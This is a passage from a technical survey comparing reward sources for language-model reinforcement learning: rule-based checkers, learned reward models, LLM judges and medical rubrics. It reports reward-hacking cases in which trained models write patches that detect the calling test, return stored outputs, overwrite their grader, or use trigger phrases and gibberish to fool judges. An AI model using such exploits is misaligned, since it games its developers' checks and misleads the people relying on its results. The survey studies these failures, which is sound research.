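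In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote 4,990 known answers in ways that could not change their value, such as adding a full stop or a line break. Any rejection was therefore an error, and no judge was needed to identify it. Four checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. Two of them were the same software library with different settings, and they disagreed on half of the cases. Spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the failures under the library's default settings. These figures don't predict error rates in training, since a policy does not produce every form equally often and can learn the forms that the checker accepts.

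*TinyV* (2025) traces most false negatives to ordinary words in the response or the stored answer. Gupta and Joshi report that 38.5% of the 226,000 rejected responses in the *TinyV* audit were correct. That is a share of the rejected responses, not of all correct responses, and it can be high even for a good checker, because a policy that is nearly always right produces few wrong responses to reject.

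### Wrong work that earns the reward

An answer matcher can also accept wrong answers. One of Xin's checkers allowed a relative error of 0.01%, so it accepted 10,001 in place of 10,000. It accepted every answer that was off by one when the stored answer was 10,000 or more, but none when the stored answer was smaller.

Bad reasoning that reaches the right answer is a false positive only if the reward was meant to measure reasoning. How often a guess is right depends on the question. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a blind guess is right about once in a thousand times, while a guess between two options is right half the time.

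In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), a model earned reward for picking the better of two research ideas and for using the required format. Late in training, its responses grew very long and its reward dropped. The responses then shrank to nine tokens, just enough for the format and the choice, and the reward returned to its earlier level. The paper calls this reward hacking, although the reward still measured what its formula specified. The formula did not include the reasoning that the developers wanted.

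Code tests leave more room for false positives, because a few examples can't cover every input. For the median function from earlier, a program that stores the two expected outputs passes both tests without computing a median. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) measured how often such shortcuts exist in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source software. Rajan asked a language model to write patches that would pass a task's tests without fixing the bug, then compared each patch that passed with the reference fix on further inputs.

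On 11 of 49 tasks (22.4%), Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a patch that was accepted but behaved differently from the reference fix. For the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5, the figure averaged 57.8% over three runs. One patch checked which function had called it and changed its behaviour only if the caller was one of the tests. Some of the differences may be harmless, since two good fixes can disagree on an input that nobody specified. On cases that the bug report described, the patches differed from the reference fix on 8.2% of tasks with the older model and 21.8% with the newer one.

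These rates show what a model can do when asked to cheat. To see what happens without such a request, Rajan examined data that developers had used to fine-tune a coding model and had kept because the patches passed their tests. He ran 873 patches that differed from the reference fix. Of these, 19.4% gave a different result from the reference fix on a case that the bug report described. A language model reviewed those and judged 6.9% of the 873 to be wrong fixes. Two other reviews put the figure between 6.4% and 10.5%. One of the wrong fixes detected the random numbers that the tests used and returned answers from a stored table.

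### What random errors do

Suppose a checker accepts a wrong response with probability $a$ and rejects a correct one with probability $b$, whatever else the response contains. Let $r^*$ be the reward that the response deserves, 1 if it is correct and 0 if not, and let $\tilde r$ be the reward it receives. A wrong response then receives $a$ on average and a correct one $1-b$. A single formula covers both cases:

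$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r \mid r^*] = a + (1 - a - b)\, r^*$$

The first term is the same for every response, so subtracting a baseline removes it and leaves the true reward multiplied by $1-a-b$. With $a = 0.02$ and $b = 0.2$, which are close to a maths checker's error rates on hard problems, wrong responses receive an average reward of 0.02 and correct ones 0.80, so the factor is 0.78.

In the coat example, a quarter of the policy's responses are correct, so errors in the reward lower its average from 0.25 to 0.02 + 0.78 × 0.25 = 0.215. On average, a correct response then scores 0.80 − 0.215 = 0.585 above this baseline, and a wrong one scores 0.195 below it. Without errors, these distances would be 0.75 and 0.25, so the errors multiply both by 0.78. This makes the update smaller but leaves its direction unchanged. GRPO also divides the distances by the standard deviation, which changes their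 size but not their sign.

If $a$ and $b$ add up to 1, the factor is zero and the reward carries no information. If they add up to more than 1, the factor is negative and training favours wrong answers. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python with different values of the factor. Accuracy rose when the factor was positive and fell when it was negative. Their mathematical model predicts that all positive factors lead to the same final accuracy and that smaller ones take longer, but real runs stop before reaching that point. According to Gupta and Joshi, accuracy in these experiments was 20.8% with clean rewards. With a factor of 0.3, it was 16.0% when the errors were mostly false negatives and 14.6% when they were mostly false positives.

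How the errors fall within a group also matters. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) used GRPO to train an 8-billion-parameter model on 374 short programming problems with three tests each, and flipped some of the test results at random. When they flipped all the results for a group of responses together, the score on separate problems stayed within 1 percentage point of clean training up to a noise rate of 20%, and within about 2 points at 30%, but dropped substantially at 40%. The small differences at 20% and 30% are within the uncertainty, since the true effect at 20% noise could plausibly range from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

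Flipping the results for single responses was worse than flipping them for whole groups. At a noise rate of 10%, the best score was 0.864, compared with 0.891 for whole groups and 0.900 for training without noise. One reason is how GRPO treats a group of eight responses that are all wrong. With pass-or-fail rewards, flipping the whole group gives every response a 1, so every advantage is still zero and the policy doesn't change. Flipping only one response gives it an advantage of +2.65 and the others −0.38, which moves the policy towards an arbitrary wrong answer. Such mistakes cancel over many groups, but they make each update less reliable.

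PPO can tolerate random errors too. Gupta and Joshi report that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with PPO reached 72.0% on MATH-500 when the rewards for 40% of the questions were reversed, compared with 75.9% without errors. But a Llama model of similar size collapsed when only 30% were reversed, which the formula does not predict.

### Errors that the policy can learn to trigger

A real checker makes its mistakes on particular kinds of response, and training changes how often the policy writes each kind. Take the checker with $a = 0.02$ and $b = 0.2$ again, but suppose that it accepts every response containing a certain phrase, and that 2% of wrong responses contain it. A correct response without the phrase earns 0.80 on average, while any response with the phrase earns 1, even if it is wrong.

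Training therefore makes the phrase more common, including in wrong responses, which raises $a$. If every wrong response contained the phrase and no correct response did, $a$ would be 1 and the factor would be 1 − 1 − 0.2 = −0.2. A measurement before training would have given the same harmless-looking 2% in both the random and the systematic case.

Training usually makes systematic false negatives rarer. If a checker rejects right answers in a certain format, the policy uses that format less, and $b$ falls. But if the checker rejects every answer on some topic, the policy has nothing to learn from on that topic.

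In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested this by training models on deliberately faulty rewards. The task was arithmetic with decimals, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, where a perfect checker is easy to write. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for up to 500 steps with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. With the perfect checker, accuracy rose from about 20% to about 90%. They then introduced one fault at a time, still using the perfect checker to measure true accuracy.

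| Fault in the checker | What the policy learned | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts or rejects at random, at rates of 20% or 50% | The task | Rose more slowly, usually to a similar level |
| Rejects correct answers with a common formatting mark | To avoid the mark | Rose more slowly to a similar level |
| Rejects correct answers in English | Qwen answered in Chinese; OLMo added repeated words that fooled the language detector | Rose after a longer delay |
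| Accepts answers close to the right one | To give approximate answers | Stalled below the clean level |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | To open with the word, followed by mostly sound arithmetic | Stalled below the clean level |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | To write imitation code with an invented output | Collapsed to almost zero |

Gupta and Joshi give the final accuracy as 64.3% with "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python", against 85.6% with the perfect checker. The two faults are the same except for the word. Egashira and colleagues explain the difference by the behaviour that comes with each word. They take all the responses that contain a trigger and average the advantages that a perfect checker would have given them:

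$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|} \sum_{y_i \in S_t} A^*(y_i)$$

Here $S_t$ is the set of responses containing trigger $t$, and $A^*$ is the advantage under the perfect checker. If $C(t)$ is positive, responses with the trigger tend to be better than average. Rewarding them still teaches some of the right behaviour, and accuracy levels off. If $C(t)$ is negative and the trigger is common at the start, training reinforces bad responses and accuracy collapses. If $C(t)$ is negative but the trigger is rare, the trigger tends to disappear before it does harm.

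The initial error rate was a poor predictor of the outcome. In another test, the checker accepted answers within a certain distance above or below the right one. When Egashira and colleagues removed one side of that range, the initial error rate fell but the results got worse, especially for OLMo. A one-sided range probably trains the policy to give answers that are too high or too low. Using the perfect checker on every tenth step repaired most of the damage where accuracy had stalled, but they had to use it on every second step where accuracy had collapsed.

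Wrong stored answers are another kind of systematic error. Earlier researchers had argued that models learn well even from bad data, using a set of maths problems whose stored answers were supposedly all wrong. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, removed the 16.4% of problems whose stored answers were, or might have been, correct, and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on the rest. The model scored 9 percentage points lower on MATH-500 than after training on correct answers, and about the same as a model rewarded just for putting an answer in a box.

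Those wrong answers were mistakes the same model had made, so the policy often gave them and was rewarded. They also stayed the same throughout training, whereas Plesner and colleagues drew new errors every time a problem came up, which let the errors average out. The loss was smaller, about 1.5 points, when only 10% of the answers were wrong. Human errors have similar effects. Zhu and Kang checked 600 examples from a dataset for translating questions into database queries and had to correct 372 of them. Training on the uncorrected version lowered accuracy by 5 to 12%.

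### Overoptimisation of learned reward models

A learned reward model has no stored answer to compare a response with, so its score can depend on length, tone or anything else that correlated with people's preferences in its training data. Each score is the response's true quality plus an error. If quality and error vary equally and independently, a response that scores 2 points above average is, on average, only 1 point better in quality, and the other point is error. Selecting for high scores therefore also selects for errors that raise the score.

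At first, quality still rises, but more slowly than the reward model's score. As training continues, the policy's responses become less like the ones people compared, and the reward model scores them less accurately. Eventually the policy can raise its score more by exploiting these errors than by writing better answers, and quality falls while the score keeps rising. Researchers call this overoptimisation.

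Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Asking people to grade responses throughout training would have been too expensive, so they let a reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for human judgement. They used its preferences to train smaller reward models, trained policies against the smaller models, and graded the results with the large one. The small models' scores kept rising, while the large model's score rose, peaked and then fell. For policies trained with PPO, the large model's score followed the curve

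$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{init}})}$$

where $d$ measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the small reward model. The curve peaks at $\log d = \alpha/\beta - 1$, and training beyond that point makes the policy worse. Larger reward models and more training comparisons raised the peak. The experiment measures the gap between two models, though, and a person might have disagreed with both.

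DeepSeek documented a case in a production model. A supplement to *DeepSeek-R1* plots a training run in which the reward from the helpfulness reward model trends upwards while performance on Codeforces, a programming contest site, declines. The developers blame biases in the reward model, which the policy can learn to satisfy without giving people what they want. They therefore used preference-based rewards only late in training.

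The researchers had already taken precautions against such biases. They matched the lengths of preferred and rejected responses in the reward model's training data so that it would not learn to favour long answers, and they had it score only the final summary, not the reasoning before it. Only one pair of curves shows that these precautions were not enough. Because programming contests don't measure helpfulness, the decline in contest performance shows that the training damaged another ability, but it doesn't by itself show that people would have liked the answers less.

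Reward models that score each step of the reasoning have similar problems. *Stop Summation* (2025) describes policies that learned to produce steps that looked like thinking without solving the problem, because the reward model scored such steps highly. It recommends adding a rule-based reward for the final answer, but a run that combined the two and doubled the weight of the step scores still collapsed at training step 365. Gupta and Joshi also report a test of whether such reward models respond to logic or wording. When researchers rephrased a trained policy's responses, 43% of its gain in reward disappeared.

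### Language models as judges

A response can mislead a model-based verifier even though the verifier is given the reference answer. Language-model judges sometimes accept empty answers, or generic opening phrases with no solution after them. Gupta and Joshi describe tests of four judges whose average acceptance rates for such non-answers ranged from 6% to 81%, and larger judges did not reliably accept fewer of them.

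Policies can learn to exploit weaknesses in a reward without being told to. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a small verifier to recognise correct answers that a rule-based checker had missed. The fine-tuning made the verifier more accurate on a fixed set of responses. They then used it as part of the reward for training a policy, and compared that reward with GPT-4o's verdicts during training. After about 450 iterations, the reward no longer matched the verdicts. The policy had learned to get reward by submitting a single symbol or a long run of meaningless text, and by the end of training its true accuracy had collapsed.

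The same verifier without the fine-tuning caused no such collapse, although it too accepted many non-answers when Huang and colleagues tested it directly. They suspect that their policy was too weak to find responses that would fool it. The fine-tuned verifier wrote out its reasoning before giving a verdict, and text in the response could steer that reasoning. Another verifier, which gave its verdict without writing out any reasoning, held up better, and its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout training.

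### Are rule-based rewards impossible to hack?

Some researchers claim that certain rules are impossible to exploit, not just harder to exploit. Gupta and Joshi cite PRIME, a training method whose developers call exact matching "unhackable", and a survey which argues that a policy cannot trick a compiler or a proof checker.

Rule-based rewards are hard to exploit when the answer is a short number. The only way to earn the reward on an AIME problem is to give the right number, and guessing hardly ever works. Rewards for code are much easier to exploit. A compiler rejects invalid programs, but a program that returns stored outputs is valid, and it earns the reward if it passes the tests. Proof checkers have a similar weakness. Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, guarantees that a proof establishes the formal statement, but someone still has to check that the statement expresses the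 intended problem.

Policies have exploited the fixed programs that compute their rewards during training. Gupta and Joshi describe a logic task in which the policy was supposed to find a general rule that sorts examples into two classes. The checker tested only whether each example was in the right class, so trained models listed the examples one by one instead. In one run, the reward and the true score began to diverge at about step 250. In another experiment, a model could overwrite the program that graded its code. It ended up cheating in 99.9% of its attempts and solving 1.2% of the problems.

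A weak checker does not always lead to reward hacking. Gupta and Joshi also describe training on programming problems with incomplete tests, where the errors inflated the training reward by about 8 points but left accuracy on other problems unchanged, and the false positives did not grow over 800 steps. An exploit has to appear in the policy's outputs often enough for training to reinforce it. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) rewarded a model for finding counterexamples in algebra, using checking programs written by another language model. One of the researchers examined 177 of the results by hand and found that 99 of the 101 accepted counterexamples were valid, and there was no sign of reward hacking.

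Training may also affect how much a model's behaviour depends on what it believes about its grader. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took copies of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a training run without safety training. They fine-tuned the copies on documents that gave opposite accounts of what the grader rewarded. A late copy broke a promise 87% of the time when the documents said the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% when they said it rewarded honesty. For an earlier copy, the rates were 40% and 24%.

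### Dropping the KL penalty

Developers justify training without a KL penalty by claiming that rules can't be hacked. They assume that a rule, unlike a learned reward model, is equally accurate on any text.

Rule-based rewards can also become less accurate as the policy changes. Answer checkers reject more correct answers as policies improve, and code tests that catch ordinary mistakes may miss the unusual programs that a policy learns to write. A KL penalty may not help much. Suppose a phrase that makes the checker accept wrong answers appears in 1% of the reference model's responses, and the policy learns to use it every time while changing nothing else. The KL divergence is then log(1/0.01) = 4.6 for the whole response. With PPO's form of the penalty and $\beta = 0.05$, this lowers the reward by 0.23, while the phrase can raise it by up to 1. With the $\beta$ of 0.001 that DeepSeek used,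 the penalty is less than 0.005. GRPO's token-level form averages the penalty over the response, which makes it even smaller.

A penalty works better against exploits that need long stretches of strange text, because each unlikely token adds to it. Even with learned reward models, however, Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that the penalty did not measurably improve the true score at a given distance from the starting model, so its effect was much like stopping training earlier.

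Random errors are a better reason to drop the KL penalty. If they scale the true reward by 0.78, then before any rescaling, training maximises 0.78 times the true reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence. This leads to the same policy as a perfect checker with a penalty of $\beta/0.78$, which is 28% stronger. Random errors mainly slow training down when there is no penalty, but with a penalty they also lower the accuracy that the policy eventually reaches, however long it trains.

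Developers can therefore have good reasons to omit the penalty with rule-based rewards, but they still need a way to notice exploits. For example, they can use a slower, more accurate method to grade a sample of responses during training, as Huang and colleagues did with GPT-4o. If the model is exploiting the reward, the gap between the two scores grows, while the training reward alone looks like progress.

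## Which reward trains better models when the two are compared?

A reward's error rate alone doesn't show how good a model it will train. The direct test is to train copies of one model on the same prompts with the same algorithm, change only the source of the reward, and compare the trained models on separate problems. The comparisons of answer checkers below all use GRPO, so the rewards might rank differently under PPO.

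### One verifier in three experiments

In *General-Reasoner*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025) wanted to train models on physics, chemistry, finance and other subjects in which answers take many forms. They collected about 230,000 questions with short reference answers from the web and trained general-verifier, a model-based verifier with 1.5 billion parameters, on judgements by Google's Gemini 2.0. Given the question, the reference answer and the short answer extracted from the response, general-verifier writes out a comparison and ends with true or false. In one example, the reference answer was 4.9 J and the response gave 4.9 N·m. General-verifier accepted the answer because a newton-metre of work is a joule, but a rule-based checker rejected it.

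Ma and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B-Base twice for 120 steps, once with general-verifier and once with a checker based on Math-Verify, a widely used rule-based program. The model trained with general-verifier scored higher on MMLU-Pro, a test covering many academic subjects (60.1% against 58.1%), and on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions (39.4% against 37.9%). On maths tests it averaged 50.4%, against 50.0% for the model trained with the rule-based checker.

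These gaps are small considering how often the rule was wrong. Out of 50,000 answers that Gemini judged correct, the rule accepted 22.2% and general-verifier 78.7%. If the rule's rejections were random, they would only shrink the reward signal to about a fifth of its proper size. But the rule-based run levelled off on MMLU-Pro at around step 60, while the general-verifier run was still improving at step 120, so the rule may have rejected some kinds of correct answer every time. A run of 120 steps is also too short to show whether a policy would learn to fool the verifier, since this took 200 steps or more in the experiments by Huang and colleagues.

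Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on three datasets. A rule checked each response first, and a model-based verifier then checked only the responses the rule had rejected, so the verifier could add rewards but not remove any. They tried general-verifier and a small verifier they had fine-tuned themselves. The policy learned to exploit the one they had fine-tuned.

| Training data | Test | Before training | Rule only | Rule and general-verifier | Rule and their own fine-tuned verifier |
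|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR (maths) | Average of six maths tests | 41.0 | 55.0 | 57.0 | 55.6 |
| Skywork-OR1 (maths) | Average of six maths tests | 41.0 | 58.7 | 60.6 | 55.5 |
| WebInstruct-Verified (science) | GPQA Diamond | 36.4 | 41.4 | 45.0 | 35.9 |

General-verifier helped most in science, where the rule accepted only 47% of correct answers. The model began exploiting the other verifier after about 400 steps on Skywork-OR1 and about 200 on the science questions, earlier than on DeepScaleR. The maths scores come from the best checkpoint of each run, so they do not show the later collapse.

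A small model that had not been trained as a verifier did as well as general-verifier on DeepScaleR. The small model raised the average score to 57.3, which is 2.3 points above the rule alone, and increased training time by about a quarter. More than a third of that gain came from AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems.

General-verifier did much worse in a third experiment. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on DeepScaleR and on their own Principia Collection. Most DeepScaleR answers are numbers or short expressions, while the Principia Collection has about 249,000 graduate-level problems whose answers are equations, matrices and similar objects. They compared rewards from Math-Verify, general-verifier and GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open model from OpenAI. The scores are averages over maths and science tests, and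 the untrained model scored 13.3.

| Source of the reward | Trained on DeepScaleR | Trained on the Principia Collection |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify | 28.7 | 16.3 |
| General-verifier | 29.9 | 9.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 30.5 | 31.8 |

When answers were simple, a model trained with rewards from a free rule-based program scored within two points of one trained with rewards from a very large judge model. The program's rewards improved the model little when answers were complicated, and training with general-verifier lowered its accuracy on AIME 2024 from 12.5% before training to 0.4% after.

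Aggarwal and colleagues conclude that even a slightly imperfect verifier can ruin training. General-verifier had agreed with human graders on 83% of 168 difficult cases. But random errors at that rate should only slow learning, so the policy probably learned to trigger the errors. This would not have been hard, since in tests by Huang and colleagues, general-verifier accepted 22% of wrong answers that opened with misleading phrases, such as an assurance that the answer was correct.

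GPT-OSS-120B had an advantage on the Principia Collection because it had also produced the reference answers, by majority vote over eight attempts. It may have been better at recognising answers written in its own style. The result still held on problems from other sources, and a different model, o3, graded many of those.

*Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (2025) trains the policy to raise the probability that it gives to the reference answer, so training doesn't need a program or second model to compare answers. This method matched or beat training with a verifier on MMLU-Pro, GPQA and maths tests.

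### Judges without a reference answer

Aggarwal and colleagues also compared answer matching with two kinds of learned reward model, neither of which was given a reference answer. A scalar reward model outputs only a number, as InstructGPT's did. A generative reward model is a language model that writes an assessment of the response before scoring it. On the coat question, it could redo the subtraction, find that 60 minus 15 is not 55, and score the response accordingly. This takes more computation because the model has to generate text for every response it scores.

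They built their main judge, a learned reward model, from Qwen3-32B. They sampled responses from the policy they planned to train and had GPT-OSS-120B label each one correct or incorrect. They then trained the judge with GRPO, using a rule-based reward of 1 whenever its verdict matched the label.

The policy was Qwen3-1.7B, which had already been extensively fine-tuned. It trained on either 3,000 maths problems whose answers Math-Verify could check or 3,000 whose answers it could not. The scores below are averages over five maths competitions. Before this training, the policy averaged 35.2.

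| Source of the reward | Uses a reference answer | Answers easy to check | Answers hard to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify | Yes | 39.6 | 35.7 |
| Scalar reward model, 8 billion parameters | No | 37.3 | 36.0 |
| Trained generative judge, 32 billion parameters | No | 41.2 | 43.4 |
| Trained generative judge, 32 billion parameters | Yes | 40.9 | 43.2 |

Answer matching beat the scalar reward model on problems whose answers it could parse, and neither helped much on the others. The generative judges did best on both sets. The competitions have few problems, so gaps of a point or two may be chance, but a lead of more than seven points on the hard-to-check problems probably isn't.

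It is less clear that the generative format explains the advantage, because the 32-billion-parameter judge was also four times the size of the scalar model. When an untrained copy of Qwen3-1.7B judged the policy's responses, the average on the hard-to-check problems was 38.8, better than with any of three scalar models more than four times its size. But with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the generative judge, the average was only 35.7. Writing out an assessment seems to help only if the judge is good at maths. A strong judge also has knowledge that an answer matcher lacks, so part of the advantage may come from the policy learning indirectly from a stronger model.

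### Accurate judges can train worse policies

A reward model's accuracy in grading a fixed set of responses is a poor guide to how well it will train a policy, though developers often choose reward models this way. The scalar reward model in the table led a public ranking of reward models, yet added less than one point on the hard-to-check problems. Aggarwal and colleagues also trained two versions of their judge on other models' responses. Both became more accurate at grading such responses, but the policies trained with them scored 41.1 and 40.4, slightly below the 41.9 for the policy trained with Qwen3-32B, which had no training as a judge.

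The best judge can also depend on when training stops. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) trained 4-billion-parameter policies against judges of the same size and used a separate gold standard to rate the results on the Elo scale, known from chess. With a trained judge that reasoned before its verdict, the policy's rating peaked at 803, ahead of the policy trained with an off-the-shelf version of the judge. By step 460 it had fallen to 501, below the other policy's 542.

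Among judges that answered without reasoning, by contrast, the trained version produced a policy that peaked at 961, compared with 476 for the off-the-shelf version, and stayed ahead throughout the comparison. This is consistent with Huang and colleagues' finding that a verifier's written reasoning gave the policy something to manipulate.

Larger judges may benefit more from reasoning. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) found that scalar reward models were more accurate than generative ones at 7 to 8 billion parameters. Generative models improved substantially at 32 billion, while scalar models gained little even at 70 billion. These accuracies were measured on fixed test sets, so they don't show which kind would work better in training.

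### DeepSeek-R1's mixture of rewards

Developers don't have to use one reward for everything. DeepSeek-R1, the finished model that followed DeepSeek-R1-Zero, had two rounds of reinforcement learning. In the second, the type of prompt determined the reward:

$$R = R_{\text{reasoning}} + R_{\text{general}} + R_{\text{language}}$$

Maths, coding and logic prompts used rule-based rewards. General prompts used a helpfulness or safety reward model, plus a format score. The language term measured the proportion of words in the reasoning that were in the intended language, to discourage the model from mixing Chinese and English. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, this term slightly lowered performance but made the reasoning easier to read.

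DeepSeek trained the helpfulness model on comparisons between pairs of responses, and the safety model on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe. The safety model scored the reasoning as well as the final summary.

*DeepSeek-R1* gives scores for the intermediate versions, Dev1 to Dev3. AlpacaEval 2.0 and ArenaHard use a language model to judge answers to open-ended requests.

| Version | Latest training | AIME 2024 | Codeforces rating | AlpacaEval 2.0 | ArenaHard |
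|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Rules only, starting from the base model | 77.9 | 1444 | 24.7 | 53.6 |
| Dev1 | Fine-tuning on a few thousand examples | 59.0 | 1534 | 50.1 | 77.0 |
| Dev2 | First round of reinforcement learning, aimed at reasoning | 74.0 | 1687 | 55.8 | 73.2 |
| Dev3 | Fine-tuning on reasoning and general examples | 78.1 | 1746 | 62.1 | 75.6 |
| R1 | Second round, with preference rewards in the last 400 of 1,700 steps | 79.8 | 2029 | 87.6 | 92.3 |

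Each reward seems to have improved what it measured. The first round raised the AIME score by 15 points, while the ArenaHard score fell slightly. The second round raised ArenaHard by 16.7 points and AlpacaEval by 25.5, but AIME by only 1.7.

The table can't show how much of the improvement the preference rewards caused. The last row combines 1,300 steps without them and 400 with them, and no matching run used rules for all 1,700. DeepSeek also introduced the general prompts when it introduced the preference rewards, so the new data may account for some of the improvement. The AIME score had less room to rise because the model had already gone through a long round of reasoning training.

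The choice of tests also favours the preference rewards. DeepSeek had DeepSeek-V3 judge the pairs for the helpfulness model using ArenaHard's prompt format. The reward and the test therefore relied on similar judgements by language models, and some of the increase may reflect closer agreement with those judgements rather than responses that people find more helpful.

*Right in the Right Way* (2026) tested a mixture more directly, on a puzzle task in which a model could tamper with its own evaluation. It combined a rule-based reward with one from a discriminator, a learned model that tries to tell the policy's responses from example solutions. Training with the discriminator alone led to little cheating but barely improved accuracy. With both rewards, the policy came close to the accuracy of one trained on a reward it couldn't manipulate. Cheating increased around step 30 and then fell almost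 to zero, possibly because the discriminator had learned to recognise it as typical of the policy. The method needs example solutions that are mostly honest, though it worked here with cheating in a tenth of them.

### Rubrics for medical advice

A request for medical advice usually has no single correct answer, but an expert can list what a good answer should contain. A rubric is such a list, with a weight for each item. Suppose that a patient who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks whether ibuprofen is safe. A rubric might have these items:

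| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Warns that the combination raises the risk of bleeding | 1.0 |
| Recommends asking a doctor or pharmacist | 0.7 |
| Mentions another painkiller to ask about | 0.3 |
| Avoids telling the patient to stop taking warfarin | 0.9 |

A language model decides whether the response meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share that it meets:

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

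Here $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $c_j$ is 1 if the response meets it and 0 if not. A response that meets every criterion except the third gets 2.6 / 2.9 = 0.90. The formula and these four weights come from Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*. They point out that an answer matcher is a rubric with one criterion. In another version, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives a single score from 1 to 10. This version worked better overall in their experiments.

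Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. They compared several rewards on 1,000 held-out prompts from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with grading criteria written by physicians.

| Training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on expert answers, no reinforcement learning | 20.4% |
| Judge gives a score from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| Judge gives a score from 1 to 10 after reading a reference answer | 31.7% |
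| Rubric written by a language model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by a language model with a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |

Access to a reference answer made a large difference, whether the judge used it directly or another model used it to write the rubric. Rubrics added a further four points or so. But HealthBench grades by rubric, which favours models trained on rubrics. In the main comparison, GPT-4o-mini graded answers in both training and testing, so a policy that had learned to exploit its weaknesses could have raised its test score the same way.

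Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) looked for such exploitation in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 check its decisions. Every 25 steps, they took the criteria for which the policy had just started to receive credit and measured how often all three checkers rejected that credit. The rate rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. In about a third of all the errors, the judge gave credit for a criterion with several parts when the response covered only some of them.

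A stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, reduced the problem. The share of wrong credits did not grow, staying at 15–21% in medicine and 19–28% in science. With GPT-4o-mini, the HealthBench score peaked at 0.293 at step 200, and the policy had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. With GPT-OSS-120B, the score was still rising when training ended, at 0.316.

Even so, the stronger judge could only apply the rubric it was given. Strong language models preferred the trained policy when they graded with the rubric, but preferred the model from before training when they graded overall quality without it. After training, answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. In the warfarin example, a response that meets all four criteria gets full marks even if it adds a false claim about diet. A criterion against false claims would help, but nobody can list every possible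 fault in advance.

Because the panel needs three expensive models at each check, Mahmoud and colleagues also proposed a measure that needs no outside judge. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less probable those answers were without the rubric. This gap narrows as the policy learns to follow the rubric without seeing it. In all four main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's scores, so developers could use it to decide roughly when to stop training.

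### Law, creative writing and proofs

In law, rules may be able to check a conclusion but not the argument for it. *LexReward* (2026) compared GRPO using a learned reward model with GRPO using rules that checked the outcomes of legal tasks and scored style by word overlap with a reference text. Training with the rules improved the final answers, but their legal basis stagnated or got worse. The learned reward model gave the best results on all three of the study's dimensions of quality, though its training data came from the same scheme of legal criteria as the tests, so the tests suited it.

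For creative writing, a rule may be able to check only length or format. Aggarwal and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on 1,000 requests from real chatbot users, using two scalar reward models and an untrained copy of Qwen3-1.7B as a generative judge. The judge read every pair of responses in a group and scored both from 0 to 10. A response's reward was its average score across its pairs.

GPT-4.1 then compared the results on ArenaHard. The creative-writing win rate rose from 6.9% before training to 15.8% with the scalar model Athene-RM-8B, 14.7% with the generative judge and 8.4% with the other scalar model. The difference between Athene and the generative judge is within the margin of error, and much smaller than the difference between the two scalar models. On difficult general requests, Athene lowered the win rate from 6.4% to 4.3%, so it would have been a poor choice for training a general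 assistant. The generative judge raised that rate to 8.5%.

Lean can check formal proofs, but proofs in ordinary prose need a judge that can follow the argument. None of these experiments compares rewards for prose proofs, and Aggarwal and colleagues left proofs out of their benchmark. The legal results, however, suggest that rewarding only the conclusion wouldn't teach a model to justify it.

### What developers use

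The training reports that companies published in 2024 and 2025 mostly describe using both rule-based and learned rewards, as DeepSeek did for DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the company also used examples prepared by people for tasks without a reliable reward. According to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), Qwen2.5-Math combined both kinds of reward on the same problems by adding a reward model's score for the solution to a pass-or-fail check of the answer. The added score lets training distinguish between two wrong solutions. Companies may use different methods for more recent models.

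The evidence for each choice varies considerably between tasks:

| Task | Reward that the evidence favours | Basis |
|---|---|---|
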